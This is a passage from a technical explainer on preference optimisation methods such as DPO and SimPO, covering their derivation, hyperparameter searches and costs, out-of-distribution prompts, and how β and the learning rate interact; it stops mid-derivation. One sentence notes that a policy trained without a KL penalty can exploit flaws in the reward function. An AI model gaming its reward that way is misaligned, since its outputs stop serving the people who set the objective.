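# Robustness of preference-optimisation methods to hyperparameter choice and out-of-distribution prompts

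## What preference optimisation trains, and which settings must be chosen

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge did not. It usually follows stages in which the model learns to imitate text, and developers use it to make answers more helpful, safer or better written. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023. DPO spread quickly, largely because it needs only a file of comparisons and a one-line loss function.

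That line contains a coefficient that someone must choose before training, and the training run has several more such settings. These are called hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters, or weights, that the model learns from data. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and trying it means training the model once. A bad configuration can leave the model almost unchanged or make it worse. Even a good score during development doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well in use, because users will send prompts very different from those in the training data.

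### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call the model a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y given prompt x. Pre-training on a large amount of text produces a policy that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training on example prompts with good responses. Preference optimisation starts from the resulting SFT model.

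Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. This gives a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Many current datasets use no human labeller, and often a strong model rates the outputs of other models instead. For the open Olmo 3 models, Lambert notes, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

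To learn from such pairs one needs a link between how good a response is and how often it wins. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

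A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Typically it is the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over the pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for straying:

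maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π_ref is the frozen reference policy, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that were improbable under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

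The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model's responses varied and stops them collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that a policy trained without the penalty can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function. The usual algorithm for this objective, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has the model generate new responses throughout training. PPO holds four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

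### How DPO turns the objective into one loss

DPO aims at the same objective but trains no reward model and generates no text along the way. The derivation starts from a known result. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference policy's probabilities, scale each one up or down according to its reward, and divide by Z(x) so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the formula round and solve for the reward:

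r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of the ideal policy π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

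In the loss L, x is the prompt, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the model being trained, π_ref is the frozen reference model, β is the coefficient from the RLHF objective, σ is the logistic function and log is the natural logarithm. Each log[ π / π_ref ] is a log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Training minimises the average of L over the pairs. The standard implementation in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. It computes the reference log-probabilities once, before the first update, since they never change. The variant LN-DPO divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. Another variant, SimPO, also normalises by length, but it drops the reference model and adds a target margin.

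Suppose that after some training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1, making it about 0.37 times as probable. The log-ratios differ by 3, so with β = 0.1 the margin inside σ is 0.3 and the implied probability that the chosen response wins is about 0.57. Before the first update, both log-ratios were zero and this probability was 0.5. Despite the large changes in the responses' probabilities, the loss has fallen only modestly, from 0.69 to about 0.55. To reach a probability of 0.95 at this β, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 29.

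Log-ratios of −4 and −7 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between them, but both responses would have become much less probable. According to Lambert, both probabilities do tend to fall in practice, and the rejected response's falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and no term in the loss determines which ones.

### The settings

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a method that works with almost no tuning. Their defaults were β = 0.1, a batch of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, with β = 0.5 for summarisation, and they say that they did not meaningfully tune β there. Lambert remembers the months after publication a little differently, as a delay while people worked out the right data and hyperparameters, above all learning rates that were surprisingly low. The settings that anyone running such a method has to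 choose are these:

- The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.
- β multiplies the log-probability term. In the objective from which DPO derives, a larger β holds the model closer to the reference policy, though in an actual run β also affects the size of each update.
- Some methods bring terms of their own. SimPO has γ, the target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's.
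- The number of epochs is the number of passes through the pairs. More passes move the model further and give it more chance to overfit.
- The batch size is the number of pairs that the optimiser averages over before each update. Larger batches make for steadier updates, but fewer of them per epoch.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) found that performance rose with more training up to a point that depended on the task, and then fell. The models' developers therefore searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs and held everything else fixed.

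β is the setting most likely to mislead a newcomer, because its usual size differs so much between methods. The searches in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) cover values from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO. *Olmo 3* has β = 5 for a length-normalised DPO loss. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting tokens, the baselines use 0.1 for DPO and 10 for SimPO, a hundredfold difference within one set of experiments.

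The learning rate does not always carry over from one setup to another either. In the *GAW-PO* experiments, the model did not learn when SimPO used the rate from its official implementation, 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the reported runs use 2 × 10⁻⁶. For KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, the same paper keeps to 1 × 10⁻⁶ because higher values degrade training. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing DPO's learning rate or β made only modest differences. But the task was paraphrase detection, where the response is just a label, and DPO started from an already strong SFT model.

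### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

An out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt is a test prompt that differs from the training prompts in source, topic or style. The difference can be small or large, and *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) includes an example of each. In the smaller shift, the model trains on questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum and is tested on questions from AskCulinary, which have the same format but a different subject and style of reasoning. In the larger shift, it trains on summarising informal Reddit posts and is tested on summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a milder definition, in which the training and test data come from different sources but share the goal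 of safe and helpful answers.

Responses can be out of distribution even when the prompt is not. The current model may hardly ever write either of the responses paired with a training prompt, for instance because other models wrote them. The model may also start to favour a response that appears in no training pair. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible responses. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between the first two and gives the third none, and the data contain a single pair, in which the first is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second response has probability zero, so a policy that puts 0.1 on the first response and 0.9 on the third minimises the loss. The RLHF objective rules out this policy because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability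 to a response that has zero reference probability.

Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so the example is extreme. Xu and colleagues found a milder form of it in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. Although none of the prompts was new, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

### Three things called robustness

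A method is robust to its hyperparameters if the results change little when the settings do. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a small example with CPO, the DPO variant it proposes. CPO was robust to its margin coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, winning 26% to 28% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, at every value tested in that range. At 0.15, its win rate fell to 21%.

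A model is robust to new prompts if its answers stay good when the prompts change, whereas robustness to wrong labels means that training still works when some pairs mark the better response as "rejected". Xiao and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness on both unfamiliar prompts and noisy labels to overfitting to the given pairs, but the remedies differ. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) handles flipped labels with a second coefficient, β′, which changes how much weight each pair carries. Protecting against bad labels can therefore add a hyperparameter to tune. The default of 1.0 worked well in the experiments, but the paper notes that other tasks may need a search for the right value. The discussion below covers robustness to hyperparameters and new prompts, and includes label noise only where it affects them.

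### How experimenters score the results

Comparing dozens of configurations means grading far more responses than people can read, so experimenters rely on automatic graders, such as reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues scored every response with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which none of their training methods used. From these scores they calculated an average, the share of prompts on which the trained model beat the dataset's chosen response, and the share on which it beat the SFT model. Such scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, but a reward model may misjudge responses unlike those it was trained on, which a test on OOD prompts can easily produce. The KL penalty guards against the same problem during training.

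The other kind of grader is a large language model acting as a judge. It receives a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Experimenters shuffle the order of the two responses because a judge can favour the first or second position. When Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people on DPO's summaries, it agreed with them 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. DPO's win rate also depended on the instructions. It was 47% when GPT-4 judged only how well the summaries covered the important points and 54% when it also judged concision, compared with 58% under human judges. Karouzos and colleagues report similar agreement for a newer judge, 62% to 80%, against 69% to 77% among their annotators. A judge's verdict is therefore roughly as reliable as one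 more person's, and single verdicts are noisy.

Judges are also known to favour longer answers and text like their own. AlpacaEval 2 therefore has a length-controlled win rate. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside a second benchmark, ArenaHard. Judges are also retired over time. The GPT-4 version that originally graded AlpacaEval 2 is no longer current, and the CPO figures above come from GPT-4.1, so they are not comparable with older scores on the same benchmark.

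The usual summary figure for OOD prompts is the generalisation gap, which is the win rate on prompts from the training domain minus the win rate on prompts from the new domain. It needs to be compared with the gap before any fine-tuning, because a large gap after preference optimisation may have been there from the start. Karouzos and colleagues measured this baseline for the shift from Reddit posts to news and found a gap of 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B and under 3 points for OLMo-3-7B.

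## What a grid search costs and what a smaller search can expect

The usual way to choose settings is a grid search, which means listing a few values for each hyperparameter, training a model for every combination and keeping the one that scores best. The number of runs is the product of the lengths of the lists, so adding one coefficient can multiply the work several times. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the ranges counted below, following the search that SimPO's developers used. Every method gets the same four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

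| Method | Values tried for coefficients in the loss | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| SimPER | none | 4 |
| DPO | 3 of β | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss | 4 of τ | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 |
| SLiC, a ranking loss with an added SFT term | 4 of λ, 4 of δ | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |

SimPER's loss has no coefficient. It is the geometric mean token probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen response. The paper calls the method hyperparameter-free, but users still have to search for a learning rate.

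These counts are for one starting model and one dataset, with a single epoch and a batch of 128 pairs. Trying three epoch counts and three batch sizes would multiply every count by nine, giving 108 runs for DPO and 432 for SimPO. A loss with more coefficients does not always need a larger search. KTO has three, but the same ranges fix two of them at 1.0, so it needs 12 runs, the same as DPO.

### GPU-hours and dollars

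Evaluating each trained model also takes GPU time. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of both training and evaluation time in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained 142 DPO configurations across eight models and two preference datasets. Training took 8,454 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips and evaluation took 3,395, for a total of 11,849. This excludes crashed jobs and the SFT stage, but the evaluations covered intermediate checkpoints and used two judges, so a simpler search would need less evaluation time.

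Evaluation time does not fall in proportion to model size, because the judge stays the same size. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, evaluation on the main dataset took 410 hours and training took 234.

In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of rental transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The whole study would cost about $32,500 at the transaction rate or $41,800 at the advertised rate. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, so the same work would have cost about a quarter less at the start of the year.

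Few people need 142 configurations. Dividing the study's hours by its run counts gives a rough price for a single search, here at $2.74 an hour with evaluation included:

| Model and preference data | Training hours per run | Evaluation hours per run | 12 runs | 48 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, UltraFeedback | 19 | 10 | $930 | $3,700 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolci | 105 | 33 | $4,600 | $18,200 |
| Qwen3-14B, Dolci | 165 | 36 | $6,600 | $26,500 |

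The two 8B rows differ mostly because UltraFeedback supplied 60,000 training pairs and Dolci about 259,000. All the figures are for DPO. A SimPO run should take somewhat less compute because it needs no reference model, but 48 SimPO runs should still take more than 12 DPO runs.

Comparing several methods costs even more. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU-hours on DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO with a single starting model, Phi-3 Medium. That is about two weeks on their entire cluster of 256 A100 chips. The grid had 5 combinations of loss coefficients for DPO, 6 for LN-DPO and 24 for SimPO, each trained at several learning rates and for both one and three epochs. At the H100 price the bill would be about $236,000, which is probably too high, since the A100 is an older chip and usually rents for less. Better reward models came out after the experiments had ended, but Ahrabian and colleagues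 kept grading with an older, smaller one so that evaluating so many runs would stay manageable.

### Why unequal searches mislead

Ahrabian and colleagues object that papers introducing a new method often tune it with a grid search and report its best configuration, but run the baseline only once at default settings. The difference in results then reflects both the quality of the method and the effort spent tuning it.

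The effect can be large even when two methods are equally good. Suppose the scores of each method's configurations follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3. One configuration picked at random has an expected score of 50, the best of 12 has 54.9, and the best of 48 has 56.7. A paper that compared the best of 48 with a single run would, on average, report a lead of nearly 7 points, all of it due to the search. In a real grid, neighbouring configurations have similar scores, so the lead would be smaller than with 48 independent draws.

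Unlike a random draw, a default was chosen because it worked, though perhaps on a different model and dataset. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO for four models in *Pre-DPO*. The best β was 0.005 for two of them, 0.01 for another and 0.05 for the last. DPO's original default of 0.1 was among the values tried but was not the best for any model. Since 0.005 was the lowest value tried, the best β for two of the models may be lower still.

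Tuning both methods does not fully solve the problem if one has more configurations to try. In the bell-curve example, a method with 48 configurations would still beat an equally good one with 12 by 1.8 points. Adding a coefficient also cannot lower the best score if one of its listed values switches it off, such as a margin of zero, because the larger grid then contains the whole of the smaller one. The average over the grid can easily be lower, and someone who can do only three runs should expect a result closer to the average than to the peak.

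Noisy judging makes the advantage of a long search look larger than it is. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. Among 48 equally good models with independent errors, the top scorer would appear almost 4 points above its true level. The inflation is smaller in practice because the models answer the same prompts and so share some errors. Scoring the winner again on fresh prompts removes most of it.

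### The expected best of k runs

A fairer comparison asks how well each method can be expected to do with the same number of tries. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this. Let F(v) be the share of a method's configurations that score v or less, and F⁻(v) the share that score strictly less than v. If someone draws k configurations independently at random and keeps the best, its expected score is

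E(k) = Σ v · [ F(v)^k − F⁻(v)^k ]

where the sum runs over all the scores that occur. The reasoning is short. The best of k draws is at most v only if every draw is at most v, which has probability F(v)^k. Subtracting the probability that every draw falls below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v. The rest is an ordinary weighted average.

Take two invented methods with ten configurations each. Method A scores 60 in one configuration and 50 in the other nine. Method B scores 57 in all ten. For A, k draws all miss the good configuration with probability 0.9^k, so the formula reduces to

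E(k) = 60 − 10 × 0.9^k

A's expected score is 51 with one draw, 52.7 with three and 54.1 with five. With 11 draws it reaches 56.9, still just behind B, and it overtakes B only with 12, at 57.2. A would lead by 3 points in a table of best results, but B is the better choice for anyone limited to three runs.

The draws here are independent, so the same configuration can come up twice. Trying A's ten configurations in random order without repeats would do better. The expected best would then be 53 after three runs, match B after seven and be ahead after eight.

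The expected value also does not show how much A's results vary. After three independent draws, A's expected score is 52.7, but it has a 27% chance of scoring 60 and a 73% chance of scoring 50. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation along with the expectation in most cases.

Such crossings happen in practice. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials for each of two classifiers that sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and a small neural network had the higher expected score with more. In another experiment, on ways to represent words in a classifier, the preferred method changed two times as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days. The experiments predate preference optimisation, but the arithmetic applies to any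 method with settings to choose.

The second experiment measured the budget in training time instead of runs, which is fairer when one method trains faster than another. If a SimPO run took 20% less time than a DPO run, 15 SimPO runs would take as long as 12 DPO runs.

One can apply the formula to real results by replacing F with the shares observed in a completed search, which gives the whole curve without further training. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate tends to be too low, because the formula allows the same observed run to be drawn twice, and derived an unbiased alternative. If five runs scored 50, 52, 53, 55 and 60, the formula gives 55.8 for k = 2, while averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different runs gives 56.3. Neither calculation can show what would happen with more runs than the search contained.

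### Measuring robustness

Several simpler figures also describe how a method's results vary over its settings:

- The peak is the score of the best configuration in the search.
- A quantile is the score that a given share of configurations fall below. The 75th percentile is higher than three quarters of them.
- The spread is the distance between good and bad configurations, for instance the best score minus the worst, or the standard deviation.
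- Normalised regret, as Mahadik and colleagues define it, is (best − selected) / (best − worst). It is 0 if the selected configuration is the best in the set and 1 if it is the worst.

Method A has a peak of 60 and a 75th percentile of 50, a spread of 10 points. Method B scores 57 on both, so its spread is 0. Ahrabian and colleagues compared their methods at both the peak and the 75th percentile, and the comparison changed considerably between the two, most of all for DPO.

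Someone who tries two or three random configurations has a roughly even chance of reaching the 75th-percentile score. The chance that at least one of k random draws lands in the top quarter is 1 − 0.75^k, which is 44% for two draws and 58% for three. An even chance of reaching the top tenth takes seven draws. These odds are the same whether the method has one hyperparameter or five, although the scores in the top quarter will differ.

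Regret is most useful for judging a method of selecting a configuration. Mahadik and colleagues used it to test choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss, meaning the DPO loss on held-out pairs. This method gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, which is worse than the midpoint between best and worst. Regret could also measure how well settings chosen on familiar prompts work on new ones. One would select the configuration by its score on the familiar prompts and compute the regret from the scores on the new ones.

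But regret doesn't measure how many points a poor choice loses. If a method's configurations score from 56.9 to 57.0, picking the worst gives a regret of 1 but loses only a tenth of a point. Regret is undefined for method B, whose best and worst scores are equal. Regret also depends heavily on the worst run. With scores of 60, 55 and 50, choosing the middle configuration gives a regret of 0.5. Adding a run that collapses to 10 lowers the regret of that same choice to 0.1.

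Quantiles and spread have a similar weakness because they depend on which values the experimenter chose to test. A narrow range around a known good setting makes almost any method look robust. Ahrabian and colleagues widened their ranges until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, which makes it less likely that one method looked better because its range was favourable. However, there is no natural way to make a range of β for DPO exactly as wide as one for SimPO, so comparing spread between methods always involves some judgement.

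### Spending a small budget

The main alternative to a grid is random search, which draws every configuration at random from ranges set for each hyperparameter. Dodge and colleagues cite Bergstra and Bengio's 2012 paper, *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, for the finding that random sampling is better than a grid in most search spaces.

Random search has an advantage over grid search when some settings don't matter much. A grid of three β values and four learning rates takes 12 runs. If only the learning rate matters, those runs test four learning rates three times each, while 12 random draws would test 12 different ones. The SimPO grid has the same problem, since it includes every combination of γ and learning rate twice, at β = 2.0 and at β = 2.5. If this small change in β makes little difference, the 48 runs test only 24 effectively different configurations.

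Random search can also stop at any point, whereas a grid abandoned after five of its 12 runs may have covered only the lowest values of β. For settings that vary by factors of ten, the draws should be uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that about half of those between 0.01 and 0.1 fall below 0.03. Random search has less advantage over a grid when tuning two or three settings than when tuning ten, and a handful of draws may fall close together. With only three runs, spacing them by hand around published values may work better.

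Pan and colleagues instead saved runs by searching in two stages. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β, from 0.005 to 1, then tried the two best values at four other learning rates. This takes 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 runs, compared with 7 × 5 = 35 for the full grid. For SimPO, they compared 12 combinations of β and γ, then tried the two best at the other learning rates, which takes 20 runs instead of 60. At the prices above for an 8B model on UltraFeedback, the two-stage search saves about $1,550 for DPO and about $3,100 for SimPO.

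The shortcut relies on β values ranking much the same at every learning rate, which is doubtful because β and the learning rate jointly determine how far training moves the model. Keeping two candidates instead of one gives some protection, but a β that came third at 6 × 10⁻⁷ is dropped even if it would have been the best at 1 × 10⁻⁶. Across the four models, the final learning rate differed from 6 × 10⁻⁷ in three of the four DPO searches and in all four SimPO searches. In those seven searches, Pan and colleagues had discarded most of the coefficient values at a learning rate they did not end up using.

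## How β and the learning rate jointly set the size of the change

A search that fixes the learning rate while comparing values of β treats the two as independent settings. In DPO they are not independent, because β also affects how strongly each preference pair pushes on the model's weights. The derivative of the loss shows how. Let Δ be the difference between the two log-ratios:

Δ = log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ]

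Δ starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour the chosen response more than the reference policy does. The loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the chain rule adds a factor of β, so

∂L/∂Δ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means that training raises Δ. The size of the derivative, β · σ(−βΔ), is the strength of the push.

The β inside σ determines how large Δ must get before the push becomes negligible. A smaller β requires a larger Δ, which is why a small β is usually thought to let the model move further from the reference policy. But the β in front of σ scales the whole push, so a smaller β also makes the push weaker at the start. Before the first update, Δ is zero and the push is β/2, which is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. By Δ = 60, the smaller β gives the larger push, about 0.0035 compared with 0.0002.

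In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update is the learning rate times the gradient. DPO's initial gradient is proportional to β, so halving β shrinks the first updates as much as halving the learning rate would. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that the average initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β. The gradients in KTO and SimPO are also multiplied by β. In IPO, by contrast, lowering the coefficient makes the first updates larger.

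### A dead zone, a peak and a decline

Kruzhilov uses the derivative to predict roughly where training stops. Suppose that a pair has no noticeable effect once its push falls below a threshold τ (unrelated to the τ in IPO). The threshold stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including noise in the updates, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for Δ gives

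Δ* = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

If β is 2τ or less, even the initial push of β/2 does not exceed the threshold, so the model never leaves its starting point. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, Δ* rises steeply, peaks when β is about 4.6τ, and then declines.

When τ = 0.0006, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises Δ* from 51 to 275, so the model moves more than five times as far. Δ* peaks at about 464 when β = 0.00276. At β = 0.001 the model does not move, because β is below 2τ = 0.0012.

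Doubling the learning rate halves the threshold τ, because the same push now moves the model twice as far. How much this changes Δ* depends strongly on β. With τ halved to 0.0003, Δ* rises only from 51 to 58 at β = 0.1, but β = 0.001 is no longer in the dead zone and Δ* there is about 847.

The value 0.0006 comes from Kruzhilov's main experiment, which trained the Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements from Nvidia. It tested 14 values of β, most of them with several random seeds, using SGD at a fixed learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 24. Training changed only small added matrices (LoRA adapters). The table compares some of the results with the formula.

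| β | Δ* from the formula | Average Δ on held-out pairs | KL from the reference, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

As β falls from 0.3 to 0.0025, the KL divergence rises from 0.01 to 1.00, as the usual view of β predicts. Below 0.0025, contrary to that view, the model moves less as β falls further. At β = 0.002 the KL divergence is down to 0.83, though this is still more than the 0.54 at β = 0.01. The formula gets the shape right, but the average Δ is mostly about a third of the predicted value. Kruzhilov treats Δ* as a ceiling for a single idealised pair, so some shortfall is expected. The model also still moves in the dead zone, and at β = 0.001 it moved much further from the reference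 than at β = 0.075. Because Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep, the agreement in shape is a consistency check, not a test of the formula on new data.

### Why the loss cannot rank values of β

The loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so a model that separates two responses further can still have a higher loss if its β is smaller. A pair with Δ = 100 at β = 0.001 has a loss of 0.64, close to the 0.69 of an untrained model, while a pair with Δ = 20 at β = 0.1 has a loss of 0.13.

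Two very different models can also have nearly the same loss. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, and again with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. After six epochs the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522. But the KL divergence was 0.81 per token in the first model and 0.28 in the second, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. A similar comparison on HelpSteer3 gave almost equal losses and a tenfold difference in KL. On a third dataset, about helpfulness and harmlessness, the losses matched less closely.

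This may partly explain why choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss worked so badly for Mahadik and colleagues. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, saw a similar problem when they trained Mistral-7B with DPO at several values of β. The training curves and in-domain validation results looked alike across these values. But on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 grades, only β = 0.01 did relatively well, and some other values left the model worse than before preference optimisation.

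The loss is still a fair way to compare runs with the same β. To compare runs across β, Kruzhilov recalculates the validation loss for every model with β set to 1 and without the reference policy. This puts the models on one scale, but it measures the gap between the probabilities a model gives the two responses, and a model with a large gap can still write badly.

### Collapse at low β

In other experiments, a small β changed the model too much. *GAW-PO* trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002 and scored it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO did best at about β = 0.02. Its scores dropped sharply at smaller values, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all its ability in these tasks.

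Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used DPO to steer Llama models towards particular values. At β = 0.05, which many people would consider cautious, the output of the 70-billion-parameter model degenerated into counting, and they had to raise β to 0.2.

Results can also be erratic. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tested 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter models, using ten small probes of logic, arithmetic and formatting. At β = 0.009 and 0.015, changing the random seed could flip the sign of a result. With so few probes the exact values mean little, but a search that runs each configuration once could easily give misleading results in such a region.

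So does a very small β make the model move too little or too much? The answer depends largely on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Kruzhilov's main sweep used SGD, but most language model training uses AdamW, which divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Since β multiplies both, it nearly cancels. Leaving aside AdamW's separate shrinking of the weights, the update is

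update = −η · m / ( √v + ε/β )

where η is the learning rate, m and v are the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient with β taken out, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The front factor of β matters only when β is so small that ε/β is comparable to √v. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, this halves the updates at a β of about 10⁻⁵ in one setup and 7 × 10⁻⁷ in another. Between 0.01 and 0.2, where most people set β, AdamW hides the effect completely. What remains is the β inside σ, and there a smaller value always means that the push lasts longer.

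| Experiment | Optimiser and learning rate | Range of β | Effect of lowering β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruzhilov, HelpSteer3 | SGD, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 to 0.0005 | More movement down to about 0.0025, then less |
| Kruzhilov, UltraFeedback | AdamW, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ | Clear learning at 0.001, hardly any at 10⁻⁶ and below |
| *GAW-PO* | 8-bit AdamW, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 to 0.002 | Best scores near 0.02, then collapse |
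| Zhang and colleagues | AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 and 0.05 | Collapse at 0.05 |

The two experiments that ended in collapse also used high learning rates, 10 and 20 times DPO's original default of 10⁻⁶. Pan and colleagues, whose search began at 6 × 10⁻⁷, found that β = 0.005 worked best for two of their four models. The models and data differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a small β causes collapse when combined with a high learning rate, and not necessarily on its own. Repeating the *GAW-PO* sweep at several learning rates would test this directly.

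*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) shows how easily the effects of β and the learning rate can be confused. It used DPO to train an added layer at three values of β. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, scores rose clearly when β fell from 0.1 to 0.01. Scores were similar at β = 0.001, which the paper presents as evidence of stability, but that run also used a learning rate ten times lower. The scores may have held steady only because the smaller steps offset the smaller β.

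### Why the chosen response can become less probable

The collapses have a likely mechanism in common with a milder effect, the tendency of DPO to make even the chosen response less probable. A single update can do this. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. To a first approximation, one SGD update on a pair changes the log-probabilities by

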